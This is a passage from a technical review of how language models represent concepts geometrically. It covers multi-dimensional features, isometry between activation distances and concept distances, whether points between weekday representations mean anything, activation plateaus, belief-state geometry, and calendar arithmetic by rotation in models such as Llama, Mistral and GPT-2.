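The existence of irreducible features changes the superposition hypothesis. In the one-dimensional version, an activation is a sum $\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i$ of nearly perpendicular directions $v_i$, where each $f_i(x)$ is a single number. Engels and colleagues replace this with

$$h(x)=\sum_i V_i\,f_i(x),$$

where $f_i(x)$ is now a short list of numbers and the columns of the matrix $V_i$ span the feature's subspace. Every direction in one subspace must be nearly perpendicular to every direction in another. Each feature must be irreducible, and features that are active together must be independent of each other.

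Any activations that satisfy this version also satisfy the original one-dimensional version, because we can choose axes in each subspace and treat every axis as a feature. This version is stricter because it also makes a claim about which axes belong together.

The independence condition is hard to satisfy in real text. Month and temperature depend on each other, so they would have to form one feature. Temperature also depends on latitude, which depends on the country. Taken literally, the condition would merge much of what a model represents into a single feature. A workable version would have to allow some dependence, which again requires a threshold that nobody has set.

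Multi-dimensional features also take up more room. Engels and colleagues prove that the number of nearly perpendicular subspaces can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in the network. However, the exponent in their lower bound shrinks with the square of the features' dimension, so for planes it is at most a quarter of what it is for single directions. Their upper bound is far higher, so the true number is unknown. If it is close to the lower bound, a network can fit far more features by representing each one in as few dimensions as possible.

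### "Non-linear" or "multi-dimensional"?

The claim in the paper's original title that some features are not linear led to a dispute over terminology. Olah wrote his note in the Anthropic update partly in response. He treats linearity and one-dimensionality as separate claims, so in his account a plane that represents weekdays can be linear without being one-dimensional.

Engels and colleagues agreed, explaining in a footnote to a revised version that their features are linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. They later changed the title to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. A truly non-linear weekday feature might turn towards Wednesday as a text put more emphasis on Tuesday. The dictionary search was not designed to detect this, because a sparse autoencoder represents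 every activation as a sum of scaled directions.

Adding vectors can represent several different features at once, but not several values of the same multi-dimensional feature. If the days of the week are unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular heptagon, the vectors for Tuesday and Thursday add up to 1.25 times the vector for Wednesday. If a text about both days simply activated both vectors, its activation would point in the same direction as that of a text about Wednesday. Representing the days as seven atomic features, each on its own axis, avoids this problem. Olah compares a multi-dimensional feature to an infinite collection of one-dimensional features, one for each ray from the origin, but the comparison works only if at most one of them is active at a time.

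He also thinks it plausible that any multi-dimensional feature can be described using a few one-dimensional features as axes. His example of midnight on Tuesday suggests that he would find the multi-dimensional description more natural if the values were continuous. Engels and colleagues report some evidence of continuous values from phrases such as "very late on Monday". It also matters whether some axes are more natural than others. When Engels and colleagues trained an autoencoder with ten latents on a uniform circle, the latents spread out around it, and no set of directions was better than a rotated version of the same set.

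One way to test this is to train larger autoencoders and check whether the same directions persist. Atoms should persist, as *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also predicts. On a uniform circle, a larger autoencoder need not keep a smaller one's directions, so persistence would be evidence for atoms. Weekdays are a poor test case because their activations may form seven clusters, and seven latents pointing at those clusters would then persist whether the days are seven atoms or seven values on a ring. Hue would be a better choice if the texts cover the colour wheel evenly instead of clustering around a few colour names.

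## Do distances between activations match distances between concepts?

The continuous correspondence hypothesis constrains only topology, so a loop of hues can have every hue in the right order but place red almost on top of orange and green far from blue. Modell and colleagues therefore add a second hypothesis, which relates the angle between two vectors to the distance between the values they represent.

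### From cosine to path length

Let $d$ be the distance between two values $z$ and $z'$ of a feature. According to the hypothesis, whenever $d$ is at most some small $\epsilon$,

$$\cos\big(\phi(z),\phi(z')\big)=g(d^2),\qquad g'(0)<0,$$

where $g$ has a continuous second derivative. Cosine similarity therefore falls as the values move apart, at least to begin with. Values further apart than $\epsilon$ can have any cosine. The demanding part is that the same $g$ must work everywhere in the value space, so one day's difference in March has to lower the cosine as much as one day's difference in October.

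For two unit vectors $u$ and $v$, multiplying out the squared distance gives

$$\|u-v\|^2=2-2\,u\cdot v,$$

and $u \cdot v$ is their cosine. Every vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, so $g(0)=1$, and for small $d$ we have $g(d^2)\approx 1+g'(0)\,d^2$. Substituting this gives

$$\|\phi(z)-\phi(z')\|\approx\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;d.$$

For nearby values, the distance between their vectors is the distance between the values multiplied by a constant. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) gives the matching approximation for small angles, in which one minus the cosine is about half the squared angle.

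To get from short steps to long distances, cut a path of length $L$ through the value space into $n$ equal pieces. The approximation is off by at most a constant times $(L/n)^2$ on each piece, so the total error is at most a constant times $L^2/n$, which vanishes as the pieces get shorter. If $\eta$ is the path through the values and $\gamma$ is its image among the vectors, then

$$L(\gamma)=\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;L(\eta).$$

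This is Modell and colleagues' theorem. All paths scale by the same factor, so the shortest path between two values maps to the shortest path along the manifold between their vectors. The length of a shortest path is called the *geodesic distance*, and they call a mapping an *isometry* if it preserves this distance up to a choice of unit.

The theorem recovers path lengths, which may differ from distances in the original metric. For example, a circle satisfies the hypothesis whether distance is measured along the arc or straight across, and path lengths are the same in both cases.

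### A circle on which cosine misleads

Suppose a network represents an angle $\theta$, such as the time of year, by

$$\phi(\theta)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos2\theta,\ \sin2\theta).$$

As $\theta$ goes from $0$ to $2\pi$, the first two coordinates (the first harmonic) trace a circle once and the last two (the second harmonic) trace a circle twice. The vector always has length one, and two points whose values of $\theta$ differ by $\Delta$ have cosine similarity $\tfrac12(\cos\Delta+\cos2\Delta)$.

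| Separation | Cosine similarity | Straight-line distance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 60° | 0 | 1.41 | 1.66 |
| 90° | −0.5 | 1.73 | 2.48 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 1.73 | 3.31 |
| 180° | 0 | 1.41 | 4.97 |

The cosine is −0.5 a quarter of the way round but rises back to 0 at the opposite point, so by cosine January would be more similar to July than to April. Path length avoids this problem because it is always $\sqrt{2.5}\approx1.58$ times the angle. This factor follows from $g'(0)=-1.25$, since the cosine is about $1-1.25\,\Delta^2$ for small separations.

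Including the second harmonic could help a network. A weighted sum of the first two coordinates can separate summer from winter, but the third coordinate is needed to separate summer and winter together from spring and autumn. Modell and colleagues suggest that manifolds bend into extra dimensions because each bend lets later layers compute more functions of the value with a weighted sum.

### Features without paths

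In a space of separate points, a continuous path can only stay at one point. The path and its image both have length zero, so the theorem reduces to $0=0$. The hypothesis is empty too. If we choose $\epsilon$ smaller than the smallest distance between two points, the hypothesis constrains only the cosine of each vector with itself, which is always 1.

The theorem therefore does not apply to atomic features, the nodes of a tree, or seven separate weekdays. Researchers can still measure the distances between weekday vectors and compare their ratios, but they need some other reason to expect a match. A tree has paths if we include the points along its branches as values, though it is hard to say what concept would lie a third of the way from *mammal* to *dog*. The tests on dates and years treat these values as samples from a continuum.

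### Dates, colours and years

Modell and colleagues tested the hypothesis on the dates, colours and years whose topology they had already examined. They plotted cosine similarity against squared distance in a proposed metric to see whether similarity falls as the squared distance increases from zero. They also tested the theorem's prediction about path length by again linking neighbouring points into a graph and measuring the shortest route between every pair. If the proposed metric is right, the lengths of these routes should be proportional to its distances.

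For dates on a circle, the Pearson correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.97. The cosines between dates far apart in the year did not follow the metric. The hypothesis permits this, as in the example above. For colours on a circle of hues, Modell and colleagues call isometry only weakly plausible.

Distances along the curve for years were not proportional to the number of years between two dates, because the curve was stretched towards the end of the century. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with $\log(2019-\text{year})$, using 2019 because GPT-2 was released that year. Distances on this scale had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. The step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long on this scale as the step from 1900 to 1901, and the years after 1970 take up about half the total length.

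One objection is that they chose this scale after seeing the plain one fail. Some scale fits any unbroken curve perfectly, since we can define the distance between two years as the length of the curve between them. So a good fit on an adjusted scale shows little unless the scale is much simpler than the curve. Their scale is simple, and its one constant comes from a release date instead of being fitted to the data. This counts in its favour, but they compared it only with the plain scale.

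A wrong scale can also produce a high Pearson correlation here. Even if the logarithmic scale were exactly right and the measurements had no noise, distances in plain years would correlate with the path lengths at about 0.93, and distances on a square-root scale, $\sqrt{2019-\text{year}}$, at about 0.98. The result is good evidence that GPT-2 spreads recent years out, but weak evidence that it does so logarithmically. Similarly, the 0.97 correlation for dates is compatible with some months being more spread out than others. A fairer test of the logarithmic scale would fix the formula in advance and apply it to a model released later, which should spread out later years.

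The results also depend on a projection. Modell and colleagues found that a simple metric usually fitted only after they reduced the vectors to a few dimensions. They kept the first few principal components for dates and colours, while the sparse autoencoder had already reduced the vectors representing years. They doubt that the discarded components are mostly noise, because these often show clear structure, and suggest that the model represents similarity in more ways than their metrics capture. For instance, Christmas and Valentine's Day might be close as holidays though they are weeks apart. For dates, the test therefore supports a match between calendar distances and distances in only one part of the representation.

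The neighbour graph is also a weak point, because a single false link across a loop creates a shortcut that can make many routes far too short. Modell and colleagues say that researchers often have to remove such links by hand. Removing them by hand is risky because a researcher who expects a circle is more likely to regard a link across it as false.

### Fitting a proposed shape

Tiblias and colleagues avoid the graph with *supervised multi-dimensional scaling*, the method behind their finding that dates form a circle for one question and clusters for another. It starts from a proposed distance between labels. For a circle of dates, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they use the straight-line distance between points on a unit circle,

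$$d_{ij}=2\sin\big(\pi\min(\delta,\,1-\delta)\big),\qquad \delta=|y_i-y_j|.$$

Classical multi-dimensional scaling then converts the table of distances into target positions. It forms the matrix $B=-\tfrac12HDH$, where $D$ contains the squared distances and $H$ subtracts averages from the rows and columns. The leading eigenvectors of $B$, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues, are the coordinates of the targets. A regression finds the matrix $W$ that best maps activations to these targets, and the error on held-out activations $x_i$ is the *stress*:

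$$S=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\|Wx_i-Wx_j\|-d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}.$$

Tiblias and colleagues report $-\log S$, so higher is better. For dates in Llama-3.1-8B, a circle scored 2.21, a semicircle 2.04, a line 1.73 and equally distant clusters 0.46. The score for clusters is low partly because the targets have three dimensions, which can hold at most four equally distant points. That is enough for the seasons but not for 365 dates. Tiblias and colleagues got similar results with more dimensions, but 365 equally distant points would need 364 dimensions. The same limit would penalize the hypothesis that the seven weekdays are equally distant, whatever the activations were.

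The method can't distinguish metrics when there are only two values, because there is only one distance to match. When the question was whether a date falls in a warm or a cold month, almost every proposed shape got the same score.

This method and the path-length test can disagree. A line and a semicircle with evenly spaced years have the same path lengths up to a choice of unit, so the theorem cannot distinguish them, but their stress can differ. When prompts referred to twentieth-century years through events such as the day Pius X became Pope, a semicircle fitted best, scoring 2.07 in Llama-3.1-8B against 2.01 for the runner-up. The even spacing of years on this semicircle need not contradict the stretching in GPT-2. The models and prompts differ, and Tiblias and colleagues did not test $\log(2019-\text{year})$, because their logarithmic shapes use the logarithm of the label itself.

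The preference was much clearer for durations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a logarithmic line, with days, weeks, months and years roughly evenly spaced, scored 2.71, while the next shape scored 1.80. But the durations in the prompts, which ranged from one day to four years, were also spaced roughly logarithmically, and Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that this may have produced the effect.

A good fit shows only that some linear map turns the activations into the proposed shape. The activations themselves may not have that shape. If each date had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, a linear map could send the dates to a perfect circle, like the seven perpendicular weekdays that project to a heptagon, or equally well to a line. Randomised labels scored far worse than the real ones (0.47 against 2.17 in one comparison), so overfitting doesn't explain the results. Holding out whole dates,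 not just prompts, would be a stronger control, because it would test the map on dates that weren't used to fit it.

Tiblias and colleagues also added noise to the fitted subspace in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B, and the model answered fewer questions correctly. The same noise in a random subspace of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model's answers evidently depend on the information in the fitted subspace, but the experiment doesn't show that this information must be arranged in a circle.

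### Learning the shape from the activations

Both methods need someone to propose a metric. Modell designed his later method, the *Manifold Probe*, to do without one. An ordinary linear probe has a fixed target, such as the release year of a song, but the Manifold Probe chooses its target along with the weights. From pairs of activations $x_i$ and concept values $z_i$, it looks for a function $f$, weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

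$$\sum_i\big(f(z_i)-w\cdot x_i-b\big)^2+\lambda_w\|w\|^2+\lambda_f\int f''(z)^2\,dz.$$

The last term penalises functions that wiggle. The function must average zero and have a variance of one, since otherwise $f=0$ and $w=0$ would be a perfect solution. The probe then repeats the search for functions uncorrelated with those already found. For each function $f_k$, a separate regression finds the vector $u_k$ that writes it into the activation, and together they trace the manifold:

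$$\hat\phi(z)=u_1f_1(z)+\dots+u_df_d(z).$$

In the time data from Llama 2-7b, the easiest function to read was nearly the year. When the first five functions were rotated so that each was close to zero over most of the range, they roughly separated the decades, although linear predictions of them explained only 34 to 44% of the variance on held-out works. For places in the United States, the best function was easier to read than either latitude or longitude, and many of the rotated functions picked out single states. A flat map in activation space would be enough to provide latitude and longitude, but the map must curve for a weighted sum to single out Kansas, because on a flat map some other states would always score higher.

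Since Modell's concepts come without distances, he doesn't test for isometry. The fitted curve would make such a test possible without a neighbour graph. Its length between two dates $a$ and $b$ is

$$\int_a^b\Big\|\sum_k u_k f_k'(z)\Big\|\,dz,$$

so we could see directly whether a year takes up as much of the curve in 1955 as in 2015. The penalty on wiggles would affect the answer somewhat, and so would the number of functions we kept.

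The probe's theory also assumes that a concept's value is independent of everything else in the text, but release dates are related to genre. Hip-hop is more recent than swing, so part of the fitted time curve may represent genre. Modell's framework also needs many examples relative to the number of dimensions, perhaps tens of thousands for the largest models.

To check whether Llama uses the curve, he steered the model with points along the curve. He took 1,400 songs, films and books, added $100\,\hat\phi(z)$ to the activation at the last token of the title for each target year $z$, and recorded how likely the model was to give a release year within two years of the target. The effect peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and had disappeared by layer 20. It also varied considerably with the target year. The model's answers depend on position along the curve, but the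 experiment didn't test whether they depend on the spacing.

### Cosines between whole activations

All these methods isolate one feature before measuring anything. A cosine between two whole activations mixes every feature in the text and can miss structure that the activations share. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) compared different vectors for the same sentence in four models from the BERT family. One vector was the average of the sentence's token vectors, and another came from a special token meant to summarise the sentence. In Electra, the two were almost perpendicular, yet linear probes on them performed about equally well on tests of morphology, syntax and semantics. In RoBERTa, the two were close together, but probes on them performed very differently on some tasks.

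Similar scores could come from different information, so Nastase and Merlo trained a small network on one kind of vector to match sentences with the same phrase structure, then tested it on the others. It still worked for Electra, which means nearly perpendicular vectors encoded the structure in the same way.

Two activations can share information and still have a low cosine. Suppose two vectors share a component of length 1, which encodes the phrase structure, and each also has a component of length 3 that is perpendicular to everything in the other. Their cosine is $1/(1+9)=0.1$, although the shared part is identical. Nastase and Merlo's result therefore doesn't contradict Modell and colleagues' hypothesis, which concerns the unit vectors of a single feature, but it does count against inferring from a low cosine between whole activations that they have little in common. Nastase and Merlo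 did not study generative models or models fine-tuned to place similar sentences close together, so cosine may work better for those models.

Even after we isolate the feature, stretching the final layer can change angles without changing predictions, which is the problem behind Park and colleagues' causal inner product. If we stretch a circle to twice its width and then rescale the vectors to length one, steps that were equal on the original circle can differ in length by up to a factor of four. So an isometry found in one set of coordinates can fail in another, even though the model behaves identically.

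*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a proposal by Park and others to base distance on the divergence between the model's output distributions, because such a stretch does not change that divergence. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares path lengths among activations with path lengths among outputs, so it can test for isometry without a human-supplied metric for the concept.

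## Do the points between known values mean anything?

Joining separate activations into a curve creates points that no input produced. To draw the weekday ring, Gupta and colleagues average the activations for each day and fit a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve, through the seven averages. The same method would produce a curve for seven unrelated words, so the curve is not evidence that a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday represents anything. The continuity of the map from days to activations isn't evidence either, because every map from seven separate values is continuous.

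Gupta and colleagues call the belief that points between known values mean something the *continuous manifold assumption*. To accept it, they require that real inputs produce activations in the gaps and that these activations affect the model's behaviour as an intermediate value would. For weekdays, an intermediate value could be a time of day, such as midnight, or uncertainty between two days.

### Time of day

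The main evidence for continuity comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the layer-30 activations onto the plane where the day names form a ring. The "very early" phrases lay towards the previous day and the "very late" phrases towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects.

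Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in Llama-3.1-8B with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 different hours. The activations shifted in the same directions, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If 24 hours were spread evenly across the average gap, 6.3 degrees would correspond to about three hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved the activations about as far. Llama does represent the hour, but mostly outside the plane of the ring, where 99.8% of the variation between the average activations for different hours lay.

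A small shift could still matter if later layers use it. To test this, the researchers used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and moved the activation at the weekday up to halfway along the ring towards a neighbouring day. If position on the ring encoded time, moving halfway would correspond to a change of about twelve hours. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute.

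They then applied a push of the same size along the difference between "late" and "early" activations, after removing the part that runs along the ring. This moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on its sign. A random push of equal size had almost no effect. Some effect was expected from a direction chosen for its link to time, but the result shows that the push along the ring was not simply too weak. At least in Llama, then, the shifts that Engels and colleagues observed do not seem to carry the time of day to the output.

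### Uncertainty between two days

Gupta and colleagues varied how strongly a sentence favours one day over another, from "always on Monday, never on Tuesday", through "sometimes" for both, to the reverse. They did this for all 21 pairs of days with 32 sentence endings, and read the layer-28 activation at the final full stop, which comes after both names.

As the sentences became more evenly balanced between two days, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring rather than around it. At an even split, the average radius was 21 to 27% smaller than for sentences expressing full confidence in one day. For days two apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the average angle from the nearer candidate day barely changed. When a sentence favoured the other candidate day, 76 to 95% of the activations lined up with that day, and they moved outwards again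 as the stated confidence grew. In Modell and colleagues' terms, doubt lowers the strength of the weekday feature but leaves its value at one of the two days.

Plotting only averages could have hidden this. If half the activations for "Monday or Wednesday" lie near Monday and half near Wednesday, their average lies in the direction of Tuesday, though none of the sentences mentions Tuesday. The researchers therefore separated the two groups before averaging. The same pattern appeared in five other sets of wordings, including percentages and odds. The evidence is weakest for neighbouring days, whose groups were too close together to separate cleanly, although a position on the arc between two days would make the most sense for these pairs.

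### Weekdays in ordinary text

Perhaps some other concept belongs in the gaps. To search more broadly, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday, from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They used about a third of them to find the plane of the ring and the rest for the test.

Activations for the seven weekdays form separate clusters once shifts common to all seven days are removed. Before this correction, the gaps between days looked well populated, because activations for the same day were scattered over a typical distance of 0.65 ring radii, compared with 0.90 between the averages for neighbouring days. To remove any shared shift caused by the preceding text, the researchers replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven resulting activations. The scatter fell to 0.23 ring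 radii, so most of it had come from contexts that moved the whole ring sideways. Subtracting the average would not have hidden a context that turned the ring, because a rotation leaves the ring's centre in place.

However, the test covers only the text before the weekday. English often puts the time afterwards, as in "Monday night", and a language model computes its activation for "Monday" before it reaches "night". Any shift towards Tuesday would have to appear at "night" or later, but the test's excerpts end before then. In a separate analysis of FineWeb text, Gupta and colleagues found that the ring shrinks to roughly a tenth of its size after the weekday token, and that the day is much harder to decode there. Later tokens therefore seem unlikely to fill in the ring, though the test doesn't rule it out.

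### Seven steps round the ring

The other condition concerns the effect of intermediate positions. Gupta and colleagues took sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and changed the activation $a$ at the weekday to

$$x = a + s(u) - c,$$

where $c$ is the average activation for the day in the sentence and $s(u)$ is a point on the fitted ring. When $s(u)$ is the average for Wednesday, this replaces the Monday part with a Wednesday part and keeps the rest. They moved $u$ round the ring in equal steps at layer 2, and measured how the next-token probabilities and the layer-28 activation changed at the end of the sentence.

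Equal steps around the ring had unequal effects on the output, which changed little near each day and quickly between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer, but steering at layer 28, close to the output, gave a much smoother response.

They also measured sensitivity to very small changes with the *Jacobian*, the matrix of rates at which each number in the layer-28 activation changes with each number in the layer-2 activation. Its *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, summarises sensitivity across all directions. Over the disc, this norm has seven minima, one at each day. These minima extend inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel, which gave the paper its title. The table shows how many times more sensitive the model is between the days than at them.

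| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, perpendicular to the space of the seven averages | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The contrast is strong along the ring but slight overall, and in GPT-2 XL it almost disappears in the other directions. The first row is good evidence that later layers of Llama and Mistral push intermediate points towards the nearest day. The last row is more relevant to whether intermediate points look like natural activations, but the evidence there is much weaker.

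The steps might also come from the vocabulary, which contains a token for each day but none for the points between them. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues mostly avoided questions whose answer is a day. In their sentences, the seven day names together had only 2% of the next-token probability, compared with 74% in weekday arithmetic. When they also removed the weekday tokens from the output before calculating the probabilities, the response became much weaker, but its seven peaks remained. Weekday tokens are therefore only part of the cause.

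### Activation plateaus

*Activation plateaus* are regions where a model hardly responds to a change in its activation. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, described them in GPT-2 and suggested that the model might be correcting errors. Being insensitive to small disturbances would help a model tolerate the interference that superposition causes.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied plateaus by moving in a straight line between two real activations. Let $A$ and $B$ be the activations after the first layer at the last token of two prompts, and let $F$ be the rest of the model, up to its final activation. They measured

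$$d(\alpha)=\big\|F(A)-F\big(A+\alpha(B-A)\big)\big\|$$

as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. When one prompt ended "the street was very" and the other "the street was in", the curve was flat, jumped in the middle and became flat again. When "a cloud of mist" changed to "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and untrained models showed almost none. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

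In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that plateaus in GPT-2 Large become flatter, and the boundaries between them sharper, the more layers there are between the change and the measurement. This helps to explain why the weekday staircase is clear after steering at layer 2 and faint after steering at layer 28. Holding the MLP outputs fixed during the interpolation removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. The boundaries coincided with high Jacobian norms in the MLPs.

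Gupta and colleagues use low sensitivity as a sign that an activation is natural, meaning of a kind that occurs in practice. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) provide some support for this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder latents and found no plateaus around them like those around real activations. But Gupta and colleagues say researchers still need to establish what causes plateaus and whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations.

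A newer result makes the sign look less reliable at a single point. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) compared real activations with artificial ones that had similar statistics, made by shuffling coordinates between real activations or by drawing from a matching normal distribution. They moved each activation along a circle and measured how fast the output of later layers changed. This speed did not distinguish real from artificial activations when measured at the activation, but it did when measured along the path between two of them. Pairs of real activations had a barrier of high speed between them, while artificial pairs generally shared one region of low speed. The height of the barrier separated real pairs from artificial ones with a score between 0.938 and 0.996, depending on the model, where 0.5 is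 chance and 1 is perfect.

The seven peaks between weekdays resemble these barriers, so the averages for the days behave like distinct real activations. There may still be real activations between them, since two activations on a continuous curve might also have a barrier between them if they are far enough apart. Testing this would require the same experiment on a quantity known to vary continuously. If sensitivity there were even, the seven minima would be strong evidence for seven states, but if it dipped wherever the researchers happened to take an average, the minima would be an effect of the method. Gupta and colleagues leave such quantities, including colour, to later work, and note that a concept with seven values is especially likely to look discrete.

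### Beliefs that vary by degrees

Probabilities are a better place to look for continuity, because a probability of 0.4 is as good a value as 0 or 1. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from *hidden Markov models*. Such a process moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the tokens can work out how likely each state is. This list of probabilities is the *belief state*. If $\eta$ is the current belief state, written as a row, the next token $x$ changes it to

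$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where each entry of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one given state to another, and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, which makes the new probabilities sum to one.

One of their example processes emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Suppose an observer starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees a 0. It was either the fixed 0, with weight $\tfrac13\times1$, or the random bit, with weight $\tfrac13\times\tfrac12$. The observer should therefore believe with probability two thirds that the fixed 1 comes next, and with probability one third that the fixed 0 does. If we draw the three states as corners of a triangle, each point between the corners represents a specific set of probabilities for the states. This belief is the point a third of the way along the side from the fixed-1 corner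 to the fixed-0 corner.

For a three-state process called Mess3, the belief states form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional final activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal, even when the map was fitted on 20% of the inputs and tested on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent everything to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting does not by itself produce the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training.

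Another process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations, compared with 31% for distances between next-token predictions. The transformer therefore represents information that is useful only for predicting later tokens. The researchers could recover these beliefs only by combining the activations of all layers.

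This process also shows that a space described as "continuous" can be almost entirely gaps, even if it is a space of probabilities. The possible beliefs fill a four-dimensional space, but inputs lead to only 36 points in it. Mess3 comes much closer to meeting the condition that inputs should land on intermediate values. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformer uses the geometry to update its beliefs, and their processes had only three to five states.

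*The Shape of Beliefs* applies the idea to a pretrained language model, Llama-3.2-1B. Sarfati and colleagues gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution. The "belief" is the mean and standard deviation that the model has inferred from the list, both of which can vary continuously. Activations for means from 300 to 700 formed one smooth curve, and those for standard deviations from 20 to 200 formed another.

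The researchers trained linear probes to recognise particular means. They could estimate the probe for 350 from the probes for 300 and 400, which would be hard to explain if the means were unrelated categories. A probe trained on one stretch of the curve worked less well the further along it was applied, so no single direction represents "higher mean" along the whole curve.

They also steered final-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards 700. When they steered along a straight line, the predictions were far too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. When they followed the fitted curve, the predictions stayed close to a normal distribution with the original standard deviation of 100. This is partly expected, because the curve passes through the average activations for means spaced 50 apart, including 500. Still, intermediate positions on the curve had intermediate effects, unlike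 those on the ring of weekdays under early steering.

The model does not always follow the curve when it moves from one value to another. When a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean moved quickly, but the predictions first became much broader and took about 300 more numbers to narrow again. As with the uncertain weekdays, the activations left the curve of confident values.

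Sarfati and colleagues also found that the two curves do not combine by addition. They predicted the activation for a new pair of mean and standard deviation by adding a displacement along each curve, but the predictions did not match the real averages. In Modell and colleagues' formula, mean and standard deviation would therefore have to be one feature with a two-dimensional value space, not two features whose vectors add.

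These experiments cover only lists of numbers, and extending them to ordinary language is difficult because few concepts there have a known continuous scale. Steering at the final layer also leaves no later layers to turn a smooth change into steps. Repeating the layer-2 experiment on these number lists would provide the comparison that the weekday study lacks, because the means between 300 and 350 are real values.

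## Do models compute with these shapes?

GPT-2's representations of the days of the week and the months of the year form rings, but the model can't do calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues gave it 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and it got 8 right. On 144 similar prompts about months, it got 10 right. Guessing would give about 7 and 12.

A shape can be visible in the activations without the model using it, even for a task it seems suited to. An intervention tests for use by moving an activation to another position on the shape and checking whether the output changes as predicted. How much this proves depends on the prediction. If an experimenter moves an activation from Monday's point to Wednesday's and the model then answers as if the question had been about Wednesday, later layers must read the day from the plane that contains the two points. But they need not use the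 circle, because the same swap would work if the seven days' points were scattered over the plane in any order. To show that a model computes with the circle, we need evidence that some operation on it, such as a rotation, produces the answer.

### Adding by rotation

Small networks trained only on modular addition do use rotation to compute the answer. Modular addition keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, as when we count days of the week and start again after Sunday. Nanda and colleagues (2023) and Zhong and colleagues (2023) worked out how these networks add, and the main method is known as the *clock*.

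Take Friday plus five days. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day $k$ at the angle $2\pi k/7$ on a circle. Friday is day 4, with coordinates $(-0.90,\,-0.43)$, and a step of five days has coordinates $(-0.22,\,-0.97)$. Call the two angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The angle of the sum follows from the school formulas

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,\qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta,$$

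which give $(-0.22,\ 0.97)$. That is the point for day 2, Wednesday. The network can then take the dot product of this point with every day's point, which is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and lower for the rest.

Two properties of the method matter later. It never represents the ordinary sum, $4+5=9$, so passing Sunday is no harder than any other step. It also needs products of one number's coordinates with the other's, which a weighted sum of coordinates can't supply. (Zhong and colleagues found a second method, the *pizza*, which starts by adding the two vectors. Their sum points halfway between the two angles.)

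### Swapping days in Mistral and Llama

Language models learn from text rather than from tables of sums, so they may work differently. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues tested two models that answer these questions better than GPT-2. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday prompts and 125 of the 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. But neither model could do the same sums when the prompt was written as plain modular arithmetic.

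They reduced the activations at the token naming the starting day to five principal components, then fitted a linear map from these to each day's place on a perfect circle. To turn Monday into Wednesday, they set the two circle coordinates to Wednesday's ideal position and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all prompts. This strictly tests whether the circle is sufficient, because the averaging would erase any second copy of "Monday" elsewhere in that activation.

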